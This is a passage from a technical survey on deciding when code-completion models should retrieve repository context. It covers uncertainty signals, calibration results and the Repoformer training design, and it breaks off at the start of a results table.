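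Even if retrieval fixes few wrong completions, confidence is still a good guide as long as lower-confidence requests gain more from retrieval on average. *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) makes this weaker premise explicit. Its gate computes an uncertainty score from the first 20 tokens of a draft answer, and the paper assumes that there is a threshold above which retrieval helps on average, or at least does no harm, and below which it brings no average gain.

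They regard their measurements as support for this assumption, but most of the numbers are evidence against it. In five of six combinations of model and question set, retrieval broke more answers than it fixed among the questions above the threshold. With Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, retrieval broke the answers to 20.0% of all questions and fixed 9.8%. These figures need caution because they imply that at least 29.8% of the questions were above the threshold, while in the main results for the same model and question set, the gate searches for only 10.8%.

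The results of Sah and colleagues are easier to interpret. For the three models, the rank correlation between stated confidence and the quality of the final answer ranged from 0.28 to 0.31, while the correlation between uncertainty and the benefit of retrieval was only 0.13 to 0.17. They also report an AUROC of 0.63 for predicting which questions would benefit. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence was therefore somewhat useful for deciding when to retrieve, but considerably less useful than for predicting correctness.

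It is unclear how much this improved the answers. The gate averaged 0.483 on word overlap with the reference, against 0.467 for always retrieving, a gain of 0.016. But with GPT-5.5 on one of the six question sets, the gate retrieved for every question and still scored 0.015 higher than always retrieving. Selection cannot explain that difference, which is nearly as large as the average gain.

How well a model's confidence predicts the benefit of retrieval can depend on how much the system retrieves. Dong and colleagues took the questions where reading one passage changed whether the answer was correct, and tested how well low confidence separated the answers that the passage fixed from those it broke. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74 in their seven main settings. When they repeated the test for reading five passages instead of one, it fell to between 0.44 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.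 The confidence score was therefore of little help in deciding how much to retrieve, although it had helped in deciding whether to retrieve at all.

### One hundred requests

A constructed example shows what a gate gains from knowing each thing perfectly. Suppose that 100 completion requests fall into four groups:

| Group | Requests | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unaffected | 50 | right | right |
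| Unknown and fixable | 20 | wrong | right |
| Unknown and not fixable | 25 | wrong | wrong |
| Known but broken by retrieval | 5 | right | wrong |

| Policy | Right completions | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 55 | 0 |
| Always retrieve | 70 | 100 |
| Retrieve exactly when the model would be wrong | 75 | 45 |
| Retrieve exactly when retrieval would help | 75 | 20 |

Knowing perfectly whether the model is right without retrieval gives the same accuracy as knowing perfectly whether retrieval would help. As on the StarCoder functions, this is because retrieval can break only completions that were right without it. However, using the model's correctness to decide leads to 25 extra searches that change nothing.

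These 25 searches matter once each search counts against the total. If a search subtracts half the value of a right completion, searching on every failure leaves a net value of 75 − 22.5 = 52.5, which is worse than never searching. Searching only when it helps leaves 65. A limit on searches has a similar effect. If only 20 are allowed, a gate that can detect only which completions are wrong has to pick 20 of the 45 at random. It fixes about nine of them, for a total of 64 right completions instead of 75.

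The best gate again beats always retrieving by the share of requests that retrieval breaks, here five in 100. Dong and colleagues found that this share can vary widely with the source of the retrieved text. They tested Qwen3-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. When the passages came from a small pool supplied with each question, five passages fixed 33.7% of answers and broke 3.7%. When they came from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, they fixed 14.7% and broke 13.2%. A perfect gate could therefore gain 3.7 points over always retrieving in the first setting and 13.2 in the second. With an average budget of two passages per question, the confidence gate beat the best policy that ignored the question by 1.1 points in the first setting and 5.1 in the second.

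Real gates have only probabilities to work with, so estimating whether a completion will be correct can lead to a different choice from estimating whether a search would help. Suppose the system can run only one search for two requests. Request A calls an outside payment service whose code is not in the repository. The model is 90% likely to get it wrong, and there is a 5% chance that a search would turn a wrong completion into a right one, perhaps by finding a similar call. Request B calls a helper function that the model can partly guess. The model is 40% likely to get it wrong, and there is a 30% chance that a search would fix it. A gate that ranks by uncertainty searches for A and gains 0.05 right completions on average. Searching for B would gain 0.30, minus the chance that the search breaks a right completion, so A would be the better choice only if that chance exceeded 25%.

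When signals are imperfect, the choice of when to retrieve can affect accuracy even if searches are free and unlimited. Suppose a model gets half of 100 requests wrong, and retrieval fixes none of these failures but breaks a fifth of the right completions. It gets 30% of another 100 requests wrong, and retrieval fixes half of these failures and breaks nothing. Never retrieving gives 120 right completions out of 200, and always retrieving gives 125. Retrieving only for the first group, which has the higher error rate, gives 110. Retrieving only for the second group gives 135, the best result, but no gate that retrieves above some level of uncertainty can do that.

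### Where the comparison with abstention ends

A tool that withholds a doubtful suggestion cannot mislead the programmer with it. When a gate declines to retrieve, however, the programmer still sees a completion, which may be wrong. Retrieving is also risky, since it can break a completion that would have been right. Without a reliable signal of when retrieval will help, the sensible default is to always retrieve or never retrieve, whichever does better on average for the system in use. On TriviaQA with the Wikipedia index, Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was more accurate with five retrieved passages than with none (55.5% against 54.1%), while the larger Qwen3-32B was more accurate without retrieval (68.2% against 61.6%).

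The risk-coverage curve also needs replacing, because a system with a retrieval gate answers every request, so its coverage is always 100%. Jitkrittum and colleagues plot the error over all cases against the share that the system defers, and the same plot can use the share of requests that trigger a search. This curve runs from the error of never retrieving to the error of always retrieving. Neither end is zero, so a stricter threshold cannot make the error arbitrarily small, as it often can when the system may decline to answer. In the example of 100 requests, at least 25 completions are wrong whichever requests trigger a search.

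Underconfidence also has different effects in the two systems. If a tool withholds suggestions when the model's confidence is low, the programmer misses some good ones. If low confidence triggers retrieval instead, the programmer waits longer and may get a broken completion in place of a working one. Overconfidence is equally harmful in both systems, because the programmer is shown a wrong completion.

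The "expert" in retrieval is the same code model with retrieved context, so it also has the model's weaknesses. A doctor may recognise a disease that a screening program cannot, but a code model that reasons badly about currencies may still do so when given the right file. However, learning to defer requires samples of the expert's decisions, and these are easier to collect from a code model. Collecting them from doctors is expensive, whereas developers can run the model on old code with and without retrieval as often as they like.

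A system can also make both decisions in turn, retrieving when the expected benefit is high enough and then applying Chow's rule to the finished completion. In the example, a tool that also identified the 25 requests it could not fix would show 75 suggestions, all correct. It would need to predict how much retrieval would help before searching, and whether the completion is correct after generating it.

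## The signals a model can give about its own need

An ordinary code model can only give signs of uncertainty, which help estimate *u*, the chance that its completion is wrong without retrieval. It does not estimate how much a search would improve the completion. Some of these signs take much longer to compute than others, which matters because a gate is supposed to save time.

### Signals from drafts

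The simplest signal is the lowest token probability in a single draft. The model completes the request from the current file, always taking the most likely token, and the gate records each token's probability. If the lowest falls below a threshold, the system searches the repository and the model writes the completion again with the retrieved code. FLARE (Jiang et al., 2023) applies this rule throughout a long answer, retrieving text and regenerating whenever a token's probability is too low.

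Suppose the draft in the shop example is `item.price)`. The model gives `item` 95%, `.price` 90% and the closing bracket only 55%, because a comma would also be plausible. The score is 0.55. It measures how close the model came to writing something else, not the chance that the code is wrong. A model that has mostly seen one-argument helpers may give the bracket 98% and still be wrong. If the gate skips the search, the draft becomes the completion, so the signal adds almost no time. Otherwise, the time spent on the draft is wasted.

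Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the completions *y* it might write for a request *x*:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Nobody can list every possible completion, so a system draws *N* drafts at random and averages over them:

*H* ≈ −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*)

Wu and colleagues drew 20 drafts per request. Entropy is zero if the model would always write the same thing and grows as the model spreads its probability over more alternatives. Entropy counts `item.price, order.currency)` and `item.price, currency=order.currency)` as two alternatives, although they do the same thing. Semantic entropy, a variant from question answering, first groups answers that mean the same thing. For code, running the drafts on the same inputs could show which ones to group.

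Measuring agreement among drafts doesn't require the model's probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that don't provide them. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) compares the model's most likely output with each of five more drafts, generated with some randomness, much as a version-control program compares two versions of a file. If three of the five drafts keep a token, its confidence is 60%. A line's confidence is the average over its tokens. This score measures how stable the output is, so a mistake that the model repeats in every draft gets full confidence. Generating the drafts in parallel limits the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

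### Asking the model, training it, or reading its internal states

A system can also ask the model how sure it is. The model either states a number or judges whether its answer is true, in which case the score is the probability it gives to the word "True". *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent relationship between these scores and the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer as it writes them, even for one model on one task.

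A model can use more tokens rating its own code than writing it. When Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o rate every line of its own functions, it wrote 432 tokens on average, including reasoning, for functions that averaged roughly 110 tokens. The model also can't give this rating until the code is finished.

Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that a language model can learn to predict whether it will answer a question correctly before it generates an answer. The model first answers many questions with known solutions, then is trained to predict its successes and failures from the questions alone. Preparing the labels and training the model takes a lot of computation, but each prediction then needs only one pass over a prompt that the model has to process anyway. The prediction estimates *u* for questions like those in the training data. In Repoformer, Wu and colleagues changed the labels to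 record whether retrieval improved the answer, so that the model predicts the benefit of retrieval directly.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Gros and Devanbu take the states from a middle layer and compress each token's list to 32 numbers. For each of the 32 positions, they keep the largest value among the tokens of a line, and a logistic regression turns the result into a probability that the line is correct. The states can come from a model that didn't write the code. In one setup, they come from a model with half a billion parameters that reads GPT-4o's output, so the result is not GPT-4o's assessment of itself. Probes need little computing power but more labelled errors than any other signal Gros and Devanbu tested.

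### Drafting first or searching first

A gate can also use the retriever's similarity score. The system searches, checks how closely the best chunk matches the query, and leaves the retrieved code out of the prompt if the match is poor. The score does not depend on what the model knows, so this is not self-assessment. The system will add a helper function's definition whenever it closely resembles the query, even if the model could have written the call correctly without it. But the score does depend on what is in the other files, unlike a signal computed only from the current file.

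Wu and colleagues call this approach trial retrieval. They use the term trial generation for drafting a completion first and basing the decision to retrieve on the model's uncertainty about it. They compared the two on RepoEval's three tasks with StarCoder 16B. For trial retrieval, they measured similarity with the Jaccard index, a weighted match of word sequences, and the cosine similarity of UniXcoder embeddings. If the best chunk scored above a threshold, they added the ten best to the prompt. For trial generation, they measured uncertainty with the lowest token probability and the entropy over 20 drafts. They varied each threshold and plotted completion quality against the share of requests that received retrieved code.

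For most similarity measures and tasks, adding retrieved code to at most 60% of the prompts matched the quality of always retrieving. The uncertainty scores did worse overall. On single lines and function calls, both approaches matched that quality with about half of the retrievals. The lowest token probability was the better uncertainty score for lines, and entropy was slightly better for calls. Both scores became less useful as the code grew longer and failed on whole functions. These shares come from curves drawn on the test data, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse.

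Neither approach saves much time. Let *T*ᵣ be the time for a search and *T*₉ the time for a generation. Always retrieving takes *T*ᵣ + *T*₉, and so does trial retrieval, because it searches every time. It keeps unhelpful code out of the prompt but does not shorten the wait for the search. Trial generation with one draft always takes *T*₉, plus another *T*ᵣ + *T*₉ for the share *r* of requests that go on to retrieval. It is faster than always retrieving only if

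*T*₉ + *r*(*T*ᵣ + *T*₉) < *T*ᵣ + *T*₉, or equivalently *r* < *T*ᵣ / (*T*ᵣ + *T*₉).

With a 3-billion-parameter model and a moderately sized repository, a word-matching search takes about as long as a generation, so drafting first saves time only if *r* is below 50%. StarCoder 16B needed an *r* of roughly 50% on the shorter tasks, and a larger model writes more slowly, which lowers the limit. Drafting first helps mainly when searches are slow. If a search takes 80% of the total time, any *r* below 80% saves time. The system could also search while the model is drafting, but then it would run every search, including those it turned out not to need.

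### Why whole functions defeat token-level scores

Wu and colleagues report that uncertainty is a less reliable signal on longer code. They did not test the cause, but the result is unsurprising because there are many ways to write a correct function. A programmer writing `order_total` can use a loop or Python's `sum`, and can call the running total `total`, `result` or `amount`. Longer code has more of these choices, and at each one the model divides its probability among several good options, so the one it picks may have a low probability even though nothing is wrong.

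If one token in 100 falls below the gate's threshold for this harmless reason, a line of 10 tokens has a 10% chance of triggering a needless search, and a function of 200 tokens an 87% chance. The gate would trigger a search on nearly every function, and the ranking would depend largely on length.

Entropy has the same weakness. Ten independent choices between two equally good options give 1,024 equally likely correct functions and an entropy of 10 bits. Doubt about whether `to_cents` needs a currency argument adds at most one bit to that total, but it would account for all the entropy in a single line with no other choices.

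Averaging the token probabilities removes the effect of length but hides the token that matters. If 199 tokens have a probability of 99% and one has 20%, the average is still 98.6%. Spiess and colleagues found that even for single lines, only 52% of completions with an average probability above 90% passed the tests. They also report that about half of the lines from GPT-3.5 that passed the tests differed from the original line, so a single line often has more than one valid form.

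### Thirty-five methods on six sets of questions

The broadest comparison of these signals as ways to decide when to retrieve comes from question answering, not code. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B. Eight were recently published systems for deciding when to retrieve, and 27 were general uncertainty scores. The test used 500 questions from each of six datasets, three that ask for single facts and three that require the model to combine several. All methods searched Wikipedia with the same word-matching retriever. For each uncertainty score, the researchers trained several simple classifiers on questions from the same dataset and reported the best one.

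They measured two things separately. Accuracy is the share of final answers that contain the reference answer. AUROC measures self-knowledge, meaning how well a method's score separates the questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval from those it gets wrong. Averaged over the six datasets, some of the results were:

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
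|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | – | 32.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always retrieve once | – | 38.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average token entropy | 0.68 | 39.2% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Similarity among sampled answers | 0.66 | 39.4% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| FLARE | 0.57 | 37.0% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.60 | 40.3% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| DRAGIN | 0.52 | 41.1% | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Adaptive-RAG uses a separate classifier to sort questions into those that need no search, one search or several. DRAGIN resembles FLARE but ignores common words and builds its queries from the model's attention weights. It had the highest accuracy in the table, yet its score was barely better than chance at predicting which questions the model could answer without retrieval. Three versions of Rowen, which compares answers across languages or across models, had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.51. The most elaborate version made more than 50 model calls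 per question. SeaKR, which uses the model's internal states, had the highest AUROCs on two of the single-fact datasets (0.77 and 0.78) but fell to 0.37, well below chance, on a dataset that required several facts.

Good self-knowledge seems to help retrieval when everything else is equal. Among the 27 uncertainty scores, which all used the same retrieval procedure, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.65. Across the methods it was −0.02, but that comparison mixes different retrieval procedures. DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG can search several times per question, which helps when the answer combines several facts, so their accuracy reflects the extra searches as well as the decision to search.

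The simple scores led to selective retrieval on only two of the six datasets. On the other four, the five scores that Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined most closely triggered a search for at least 90% of the questions. On TriviaQA, similarity among sampled answers triggered a search for 22% of questions and gave 64.6% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for never retrieving and 61.0% for always retrieving. With 500 questions, differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The call counts also appear to omit the extra samples this score requires, which would make it look more efficient than it is.

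These results are only suggestive for code. Factual answers are the easiest case for an uncertainty score because they are a few words long and have few valid forms.

In July 2026, Sah and colleagues ran their stated-confidence gate on the same six benchmarks with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. It retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving but used 28.2% more tokens, because every question needed a first call to get the model's confidence. When the gate required complete confidence to skip retrieval, it sent nearly every question to retrieval with GPT-5.5 but only 62.8% with Gemini.

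Sah and colleagues also compared their confidence gate with one that picked the same number of questions at random, and the random gate scored 0.024 lower on word overlap with the reference answer. As with the confidence gate's small lead over always retrieving, part of this gap probably does not come from choosing the right questions, because the random gate reused answers from runs without the confidence step. When each model and benchmark was tested separately, only three of the 18 differences between the confidence gate and always retrieving were statistically significant, two in favour of the gate and one against it.

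### How well code models know when they are wrong

Research on calibration in code models tests whether a model's confidence predicts correct code, not whether it predicts that retrieval will help. In 2024, Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all long outdated, fill in 1,988 lines from 50 open-source Python projects, and checked the results with each project's tests. The models also wrote short functions and repaired bugs.

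Their main measure was the Brier skill score. The Brier score *B* is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the code is right and 0 if it is wrong. The skill score compares it with a forecaster who always states the overall success rate *a*, and whose Brier score is therefore *a*(1 − *a*):

skill = 1 − *B* / (*a*(1 − *a*))

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and the constant forecaster, which ignores the individual case, scores 0. A negative score means a forecaster does worse than the constant one. Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

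On line completion, GPT-3.5's average token probability had a skill of −0.87 and its stated confidence −0.92. The product of all token probabilities, which is the model's probability for the whole line, did better at −0.03. Spiess and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to labelled examples so that the scores better match how often the model is right. This raised the skill of the two token-based measures to 0.08 and 0.07. Stated confidence rose only to zero, so it gave almost no usable information about which lines were right.

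Spiess and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, marked right or wrong, before asking whether a new one was correct. The skill after scaling was still zero with random examples, but it reached 0.15, the best result for line completion, when the examples resembled the new case. This method needs a log of past completions with known outcomes and a search through that log, which is a drawback for a gate meant to avoid searching.

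Gros and Devanbu moved from whole outputs to single lines in December 2025. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote functions for four benchmarks, one of which, RepoCod, comes from real GitHub projects. When a function failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest repair that would make it pass. The lines that the repair changed counted as wrong. The AUROCs for telling right lines from wrong ones were:

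| Signal | GPT-4o, all benchmarks | GPT-4o, RepoCod only | Qwen, all benchmarks | Qwen, RepoCod only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among five drafts | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | – | 0.83 | – |

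The probes did best on the combined data, with skill scores after scaling of up to 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Qwen. Some of this skill may come from recognising which benchmark a problem belongs to. GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in the easiest benchmark and 24% of those in RepoCod, so a probe could improve its predictions considerably just by telling the two apart. The dashes are there because Gros and Devanbu reported separate RepoCod results only for probes trained on the other benchmarks, which tests transfer to unfamiliar code.

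On RepoCod, the benchmark closest to everyday programming, agreement among drafts was the best of the three signals that need no such training. This is consistent with the failure of entropy on whole functions, because entropy adds up harmless choices and real uncertainty into one number for the function, while Gros and Devanbu score each line separately. A retrieval gate would still have to turn the line scores into one decision, which Gros and Devanbu did not test.

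Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked whether better calibration makes such scores more useful. They tested seven code models on classifying code rather than writing it. One task was to label code as vulnerable or safe, and the other was to identify the type of defect. For each model, they computed up to 13 uncertainty signals and applied three standard recalibration methods. Before recalibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 2 to 49 percentage points on the vulnerability task and reached 72 points on the defect task.

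Recalibration often closed most of the gap without making the scores better at picking out mistakes. For CodeBERT, one of the seven models, it cut the gap for an entropy score on the vulnerability task from 12.9 to 2.2 points. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured a score's usefulness by the model's accuracy on the cases that aren't rejected, averaged over all rejection rates. This average stayed at about 0.754. CodeBERT is right 63% of the time, so rejecting cases in random order would give 0.63, and rejecting all the mistakes first would give 0.92.

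The 72-point gap was for another of CodeBERT's scores, and recalibration reduced it to 0.1 points. Scores of that type were still clearly worse at ranking than plain confidence (0.77 to 0.84, against 0.92 to 0.93). Recalibration can make a calibration gap this small by pushing nearly all the scores towards the average success rate, which Spiess and colleagues call bucket collapse. A retrieval gate that used such scores would search for nearly every request or for almost none.

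## Repoformer: a code model trained to request retrieval

Repoformer (2024) was the first full design for a code model that decides for itself whether to retrieve. It predicts whether retrieval will help, which an uncertainty score does not. To create the training labels, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles and Amazon had a small code model complete 360,000 gaps in public Python code, each once with retrieved code and once without, and compared the two results.

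Question-answering systems were also becoming selective about retrieval. SKR collected questions on which retrieval had not helped and used them to recognise similar ones, while Self-RAG learned from GPT-4's judgements. For code, *A Lightweight Framework for Adaptive Retrieval In Code Completion With Critique Model* (2024) followed Repoformer within three months and used a separate critique model to decide whether to retrieve. Repoformer needs neither a second model nor outside judgements, because the public code already contains the right answer for every gap.

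### From public code to training labels

The raw material was 18,000 Python repositories from the Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code. Wu and colleagues kept only repositories with at least five Python files, three imports per file and two imports per file from the same project. Files in such projects depend on one another, so retrieval has a chance to help. They then made the training examples as follows:

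1. Cut a repository into pieces of 10 lines, sort the pieces into groups of similar ones (one group for every five pieces), and pick one piece from each group. This keeps near-copies out of the data.
2. Remove a few consecutive lines from the piece, three on average. These lines are the reference.
3. Search the rest of the repository with the code around the gap, and keep the three chunks with the highest Jaccard index.
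4. Have StarCoderBase 1B fill the gap twice, once with the three chunks in the prompt and once without.
5. Label the example positive if the completion with retrieved code has the higher edit similarity to the reference, and negative otherwise.

A second set of examples came from functions of 3 to 30 lines, with the whole body removed. Suppose the missing line in the shop example is `total += to_cents(item.price, order.currency)`. Without retrieval, the model leaves out the currency and scores 0.64. With the helper's definition retrieved, it gets the line exactly right and scores 1, so the label is positive. If the missing line is instead `total = 0`, the model scores 1 with or without retrieval, so the label is negative.

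The procedure produced 240,000 chunk examples, of which 30.2% were positive, and 120,000 function examples, of which 35.2% were positive. It needs no human annotators or unit tests.

The labels are somewhat crude. Any increase in edit similarity produces a positive label, so a comment that comes one character closer to the original gets the same label as a corrected function call. The negative label covers both cases where retrieval makes no difference and cases where it makes the completion worse.

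The searches in training also differ from those in the tests. In training, the query contains code from both sides of the gap, and in half of the examples it includes the missing lines. Wu and colleagues included those lines so that the model would also suit systems that search a second time with a draft, as RepoCoder does. In the tests, the query is only the code before the gap, and the prompt has room for up to ten chunks, compared with three in training.

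All the labels record whether retrieval helped StarCoderBase 1B, but Wu and colleagues used them to train models of 1, 3, 7 and 16 billion parameters. The largest Repoformer therefore learned to predict when retrieval helps a model one-sixteenth its size.

### The two losses

Wu and colleagues added two tokens to the model's vocabulary. The first marks the end of the current file, which includes the code after the gap, and the second requests retrieval. A positive training example, where retrieved code improved the completion, contains the current file, the end-of-file token, the request token, the retrieved code and finally the missing lines. A negative example goes straight from the end of the file to the missing lines.

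Training reduces the sum of two losses. Let *x* be the current file with its gap, *R*(*x*) the retrieved code and *Y* the missing lines. The decision loss, as the paper prints it, is

*L*(decision) = −log *p*(request | *x*)

and the completion loss is

*L*(completion) = −log *p*(*Y* | *x*, *R*(*x*)) for positive examples

*L*(completion) = −log *p*(*Y* | *x*) for negative examples

The total loss is λ · *L*(decision) + *L*(completion). Wu and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.2 to 5 and chose 1 based on completion quality on held-out repositories. Training on eight A100 GPUs took 8 hours for the smallest model and 50 hours for the largest.

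The printed decision loss cannot be complete. It only rewards a high probability for the request token, so a model that minimised it would ask for retrieval every time. Yet in one setting the trained 1B model requests retrieval for only 18% of function calls. The negative examples must therefore push the probability down. With the standard loss for a yes-or-no label, the missing half would be

*L*(decision) = −log(1 − *p*(request | *x*)) for negative examples

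The README that Wu and colleagues published with their code does not give the loss, but it confirms that they added only two tokens, so the model has no special token for declining retrieval. In a negative example, the ordinary marker that opens the gap follows the end of the file, and the paper states that the model is not trained to predict such markers. It is therefore uncertain how the negative examples enter the loss.

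If the standard form is right, one can work out what the model learns to report. Suppose a share π of similar requests has a positive label. The average decision loss on them is

−π log *p* − (1 − π) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = π. The ideal output is therefore the probability that retrieval improves the completion at all. This is much closer to what a gate needs than *u*, the chance of failure without retrieval, because it depends both on what the model already knows and on whether other files contain anything useful. It still differs from the expected benefit E[*B*], because the size of an improvement does not count.

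For example, suppose retrieval has a 40% chance of raising one completion's edit similarity by 0.05 and a 15% chance of raising another's by 0.6, and otherwise has no effect. The expected benefits are 0.02 and 0.09. With a threshold of 20%, an ideally trained Repoformer retrieves for the first completion but not the second, even though the second has the larger expected benefit.

### The decision in use

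When a request arrives, the model reads the current file up to the end-of-file token, and the system checks the probability of the request token. This takes one pass over the prompt, without a draft or a trial search. Wu and colleagues tested two rules for deciding when to retrieve. Greedy selection retrieves if the request token is the most likely next token. Threshold selection retrieves if its probability exceeds a fixed value, set at 0.15 for whole functions and 0.2 for everything else.

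Such low thresholds make sense because most unnecessary retrievals don't make the code worse. If retrieval has a 25% chance of improving a completion and a 5% chance of worsening it by a similar amount, retrieving is better whenever time allows.

To measure speed, Wu and colleagues assumed a system that starts three processes at once: the decision, a completion without retrieval, and a search followed by a completion with retrieval. When the decision is ready, the system waits for the completion it calls for and ignores the other. A request without retrieval then takes only the time of a generation, and one with retrieval takes the time of a search plus a generation. The decision adds no delay because it finishes before either completion. If all searches take equally long, the saving compared with always retrieving is

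time saved = (share of requests without retrieval) × (search time / total time with a search).

If searching takes 80% of the total time, retrieving for only a fifth of requests saves 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of that time. The 1B Repoformer saved about this much with greedy selection.

These savings are in waiting time. The assumed system starts a search for every request, whatever the gate decides, so the computer still does at least part of the work that the gate was meant to avoid. A system that started a search only after the gate called for one would run fewer searches, but the programmer would wait slightly longer for each completion that needs retrieved context.

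### The main results

Wu and colleagues compared Repoformer, using threshold selection, with StarCoder models that retrieve for every request. Repoformer did better at every size, on every task and by every measure. Some of the results were as follows, with the StarCoder model's score before the arrow and Repoformer's after it:

| Size | Function calls, edit similarity | Chunks, edit similarity | Function bodies, tests passed |
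|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 69.2 → 72.7 | 63.7 → 70.0 | 25.7% → 28.8% |
| 3B | 72.6 → 75.0 | 67.7 → 72.2 | 29.7% → 33.0% |
| 7B | 73.7 → 76.9 | 69.5 → 74.2 | 31.4% → 35.2% |
| 16B | 74.5 → 77.9 | 71.9 → 75.5 | 42.9% → 44.2% |

The function calls and function bodies come from RepoEval, and the chunks come from CrossCodeLongEval. Between 6 and 17 more of RepoEval's 455 functions passed their unit tests. Exact matches on single lines rose by 3.2 points for the 1B model, but only by 0.2 for the 7B model and 0.5 for the 16B model.

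Wu and colleagues also report that the 3B Repoformer performs on par with StarCoder 16B when the larger model always retrieves. This roughly holds for edit similarity, where the smaller model scores 75.0 against 74.5 on function calls and 72.2 against 71.9 on chunks. But it doesn't hold for whether the code works, since the 3B Repoformer passed the tests on 33.0% of functions and StarCoder 16B on 42.9%.

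The 1B model published on Hugging Face as *repoformer 1b* is a "personal reproduction" trained on about 300,000 examples, so its results may differ from those in the paper.

### How much of the gain comes from the gate?

Repoformer differs from StarCoder in two ways, since it can decline to retrieve and has also had extra training in filling gaps in Python code. To isolate the effect of selective retrieval, we need to compare Repoformer with and without it. On function calls, the 1B model scores 72.02 in edit similarity when it always retrieves and 72.72 when the gate decides. On chunks, it scores 69.95 and 69.97, respectively.

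Wu and colleagues also trained several variants of the 1B model, which allow a finer breakdown of the results on CrossCodeLongEval's two tasks. The first four systems in the table always retrieve, and each row changes one thing from the row above. The scores are edit similarities.

| System | Chunks | Change | Function bodies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 1B | 63.73 | – | 50.50 | – |
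| Trained to fill gaps, without retrieved code | 68.85 | +5.12 | 52.12 | +1.62 |
| Trained to fill gaps, with retrieved code | 70.45 | +1.60 | 53.90 | +1.78 |
| Decision loss added (Repoformer) | 69.95 | −0.50 | 53.56 | −0.34 |
| Repoformer, with the gate deciding | 69.97 | +0.02 | 53.71 | +0.15 |

On chunks, ordinary training in filling gaps accounts for 5.12 of the 6.24 points that Repoformer gains over StarCoderBase. The fine-tuned model scores 66.22 even without retrieval, more than StarCoderBase scores with it. An effect this large is less surprising because Wu and colleagues made CrossCodeLongEval with the same sampling procedure as the training data, though on different repositories, so the extra training prepared Repoformer for exactly this kind of gap.

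On function bodies, training with retrieved code mattered about as much as training to fill gaps. The gate added little in either case. The variant that always retrieved, and was never trained to decide, was slightly more accurate on both tasks than Repoformer with its gate. Compared with this variant, the ability to select improves only speed, although Wu and colleagues write that it boosts both accuracy and speed.

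The same is true when the 1B Repoformer decides when to retrieve for larger models that have had no such training. Their edit similarity rises by at most about one point when completing RepoEval's lines and function calls.

Repoformer's gate still does better than random choice. On chunks, retrieving for every request raises the fine-tuned model's score from 66.22 to 69.95, so a gate that retrieved for a random 75% of requests would be expected to score 69.02. Repoformer's gate also retrieved for 75% and scored 69.97. On function bodies it retrieved for 76% and scored 53.71, where random choice would give about 52.65. Retrieval would have made almost no difference on average for the quarter of chunks that the gate skipped, and it added 5.0 points for the rest. On RepoEval's function calls, retrieval would have lowered the skipped requests' scores by an average of 1.8 points.

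Repoformer can thus identify a group of requests for which retrieval is, on average, useless or slightly harmful. With these models and retrievers, skipping retrieval for those requests can improve average performance only a little, because it seldom does much damage there.

The 1B Repoformer completes 14 more functions correctly than StarCoderBase. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the gate and how much from the fine-tuning, because the tables give no unit-test result for a Repoformer that always retrieves.

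### When the gate stops deciding

The gate can easily fail in training. In one variant, Wu and colleagues used a single loss for the retrieval decision and the completion, instead of giving the decision its own. The probability of the request token then rose to almost 1 for every input, so the model always retrieved, even with a threshold of 0.99.

They explain that the completion's many tokens outweigh the decision's single token. The function bodies in CrossCodeLongEval average 111 tokens, so if every token counts equally, the decision makes up less than 1% of the loss on such an example. This explains why the model would learn the decision poorly, but not why it would always request retrieval. A model that had learned only the average of the labels would give the request token a probability of about 32%. One would expect a probability near 1 if positive examples trained the model to produce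 the request token and negative examples had no target in its place. The decision loss printed in the paper also lacks a target for negative examples, although the paper does not link this to the model always requesting retrieval.

The gate's failure showed only in the retrieval rate. It would have been hard to notice from the quality of the code, because this variant scored slightly higher than Repoformer on both chunks (70.21) and function bodies (53.93).

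The position of the retrieved code also matters. In another variant, the request token and the retrieved code came after the marker that opens the gap, as if the model had fetched the code while writing. The score on chunks fell only slightly, to 69.35, but the score on function bodies fell to 26.50, about half of Repoformer's. Wu and colleagues suspect that the change broke the gap-filling pattern StarCoder had learned in its original training.

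### Greedy or threshold selection

The two selection rules lead to very different amounts of retrieval. On RepoEval, Wu and colleagues measured:

| Model and rule | Function calls: edit similarity | Retrieved | Time saved | Lines: edit similarity | Retrieved | Time saved |
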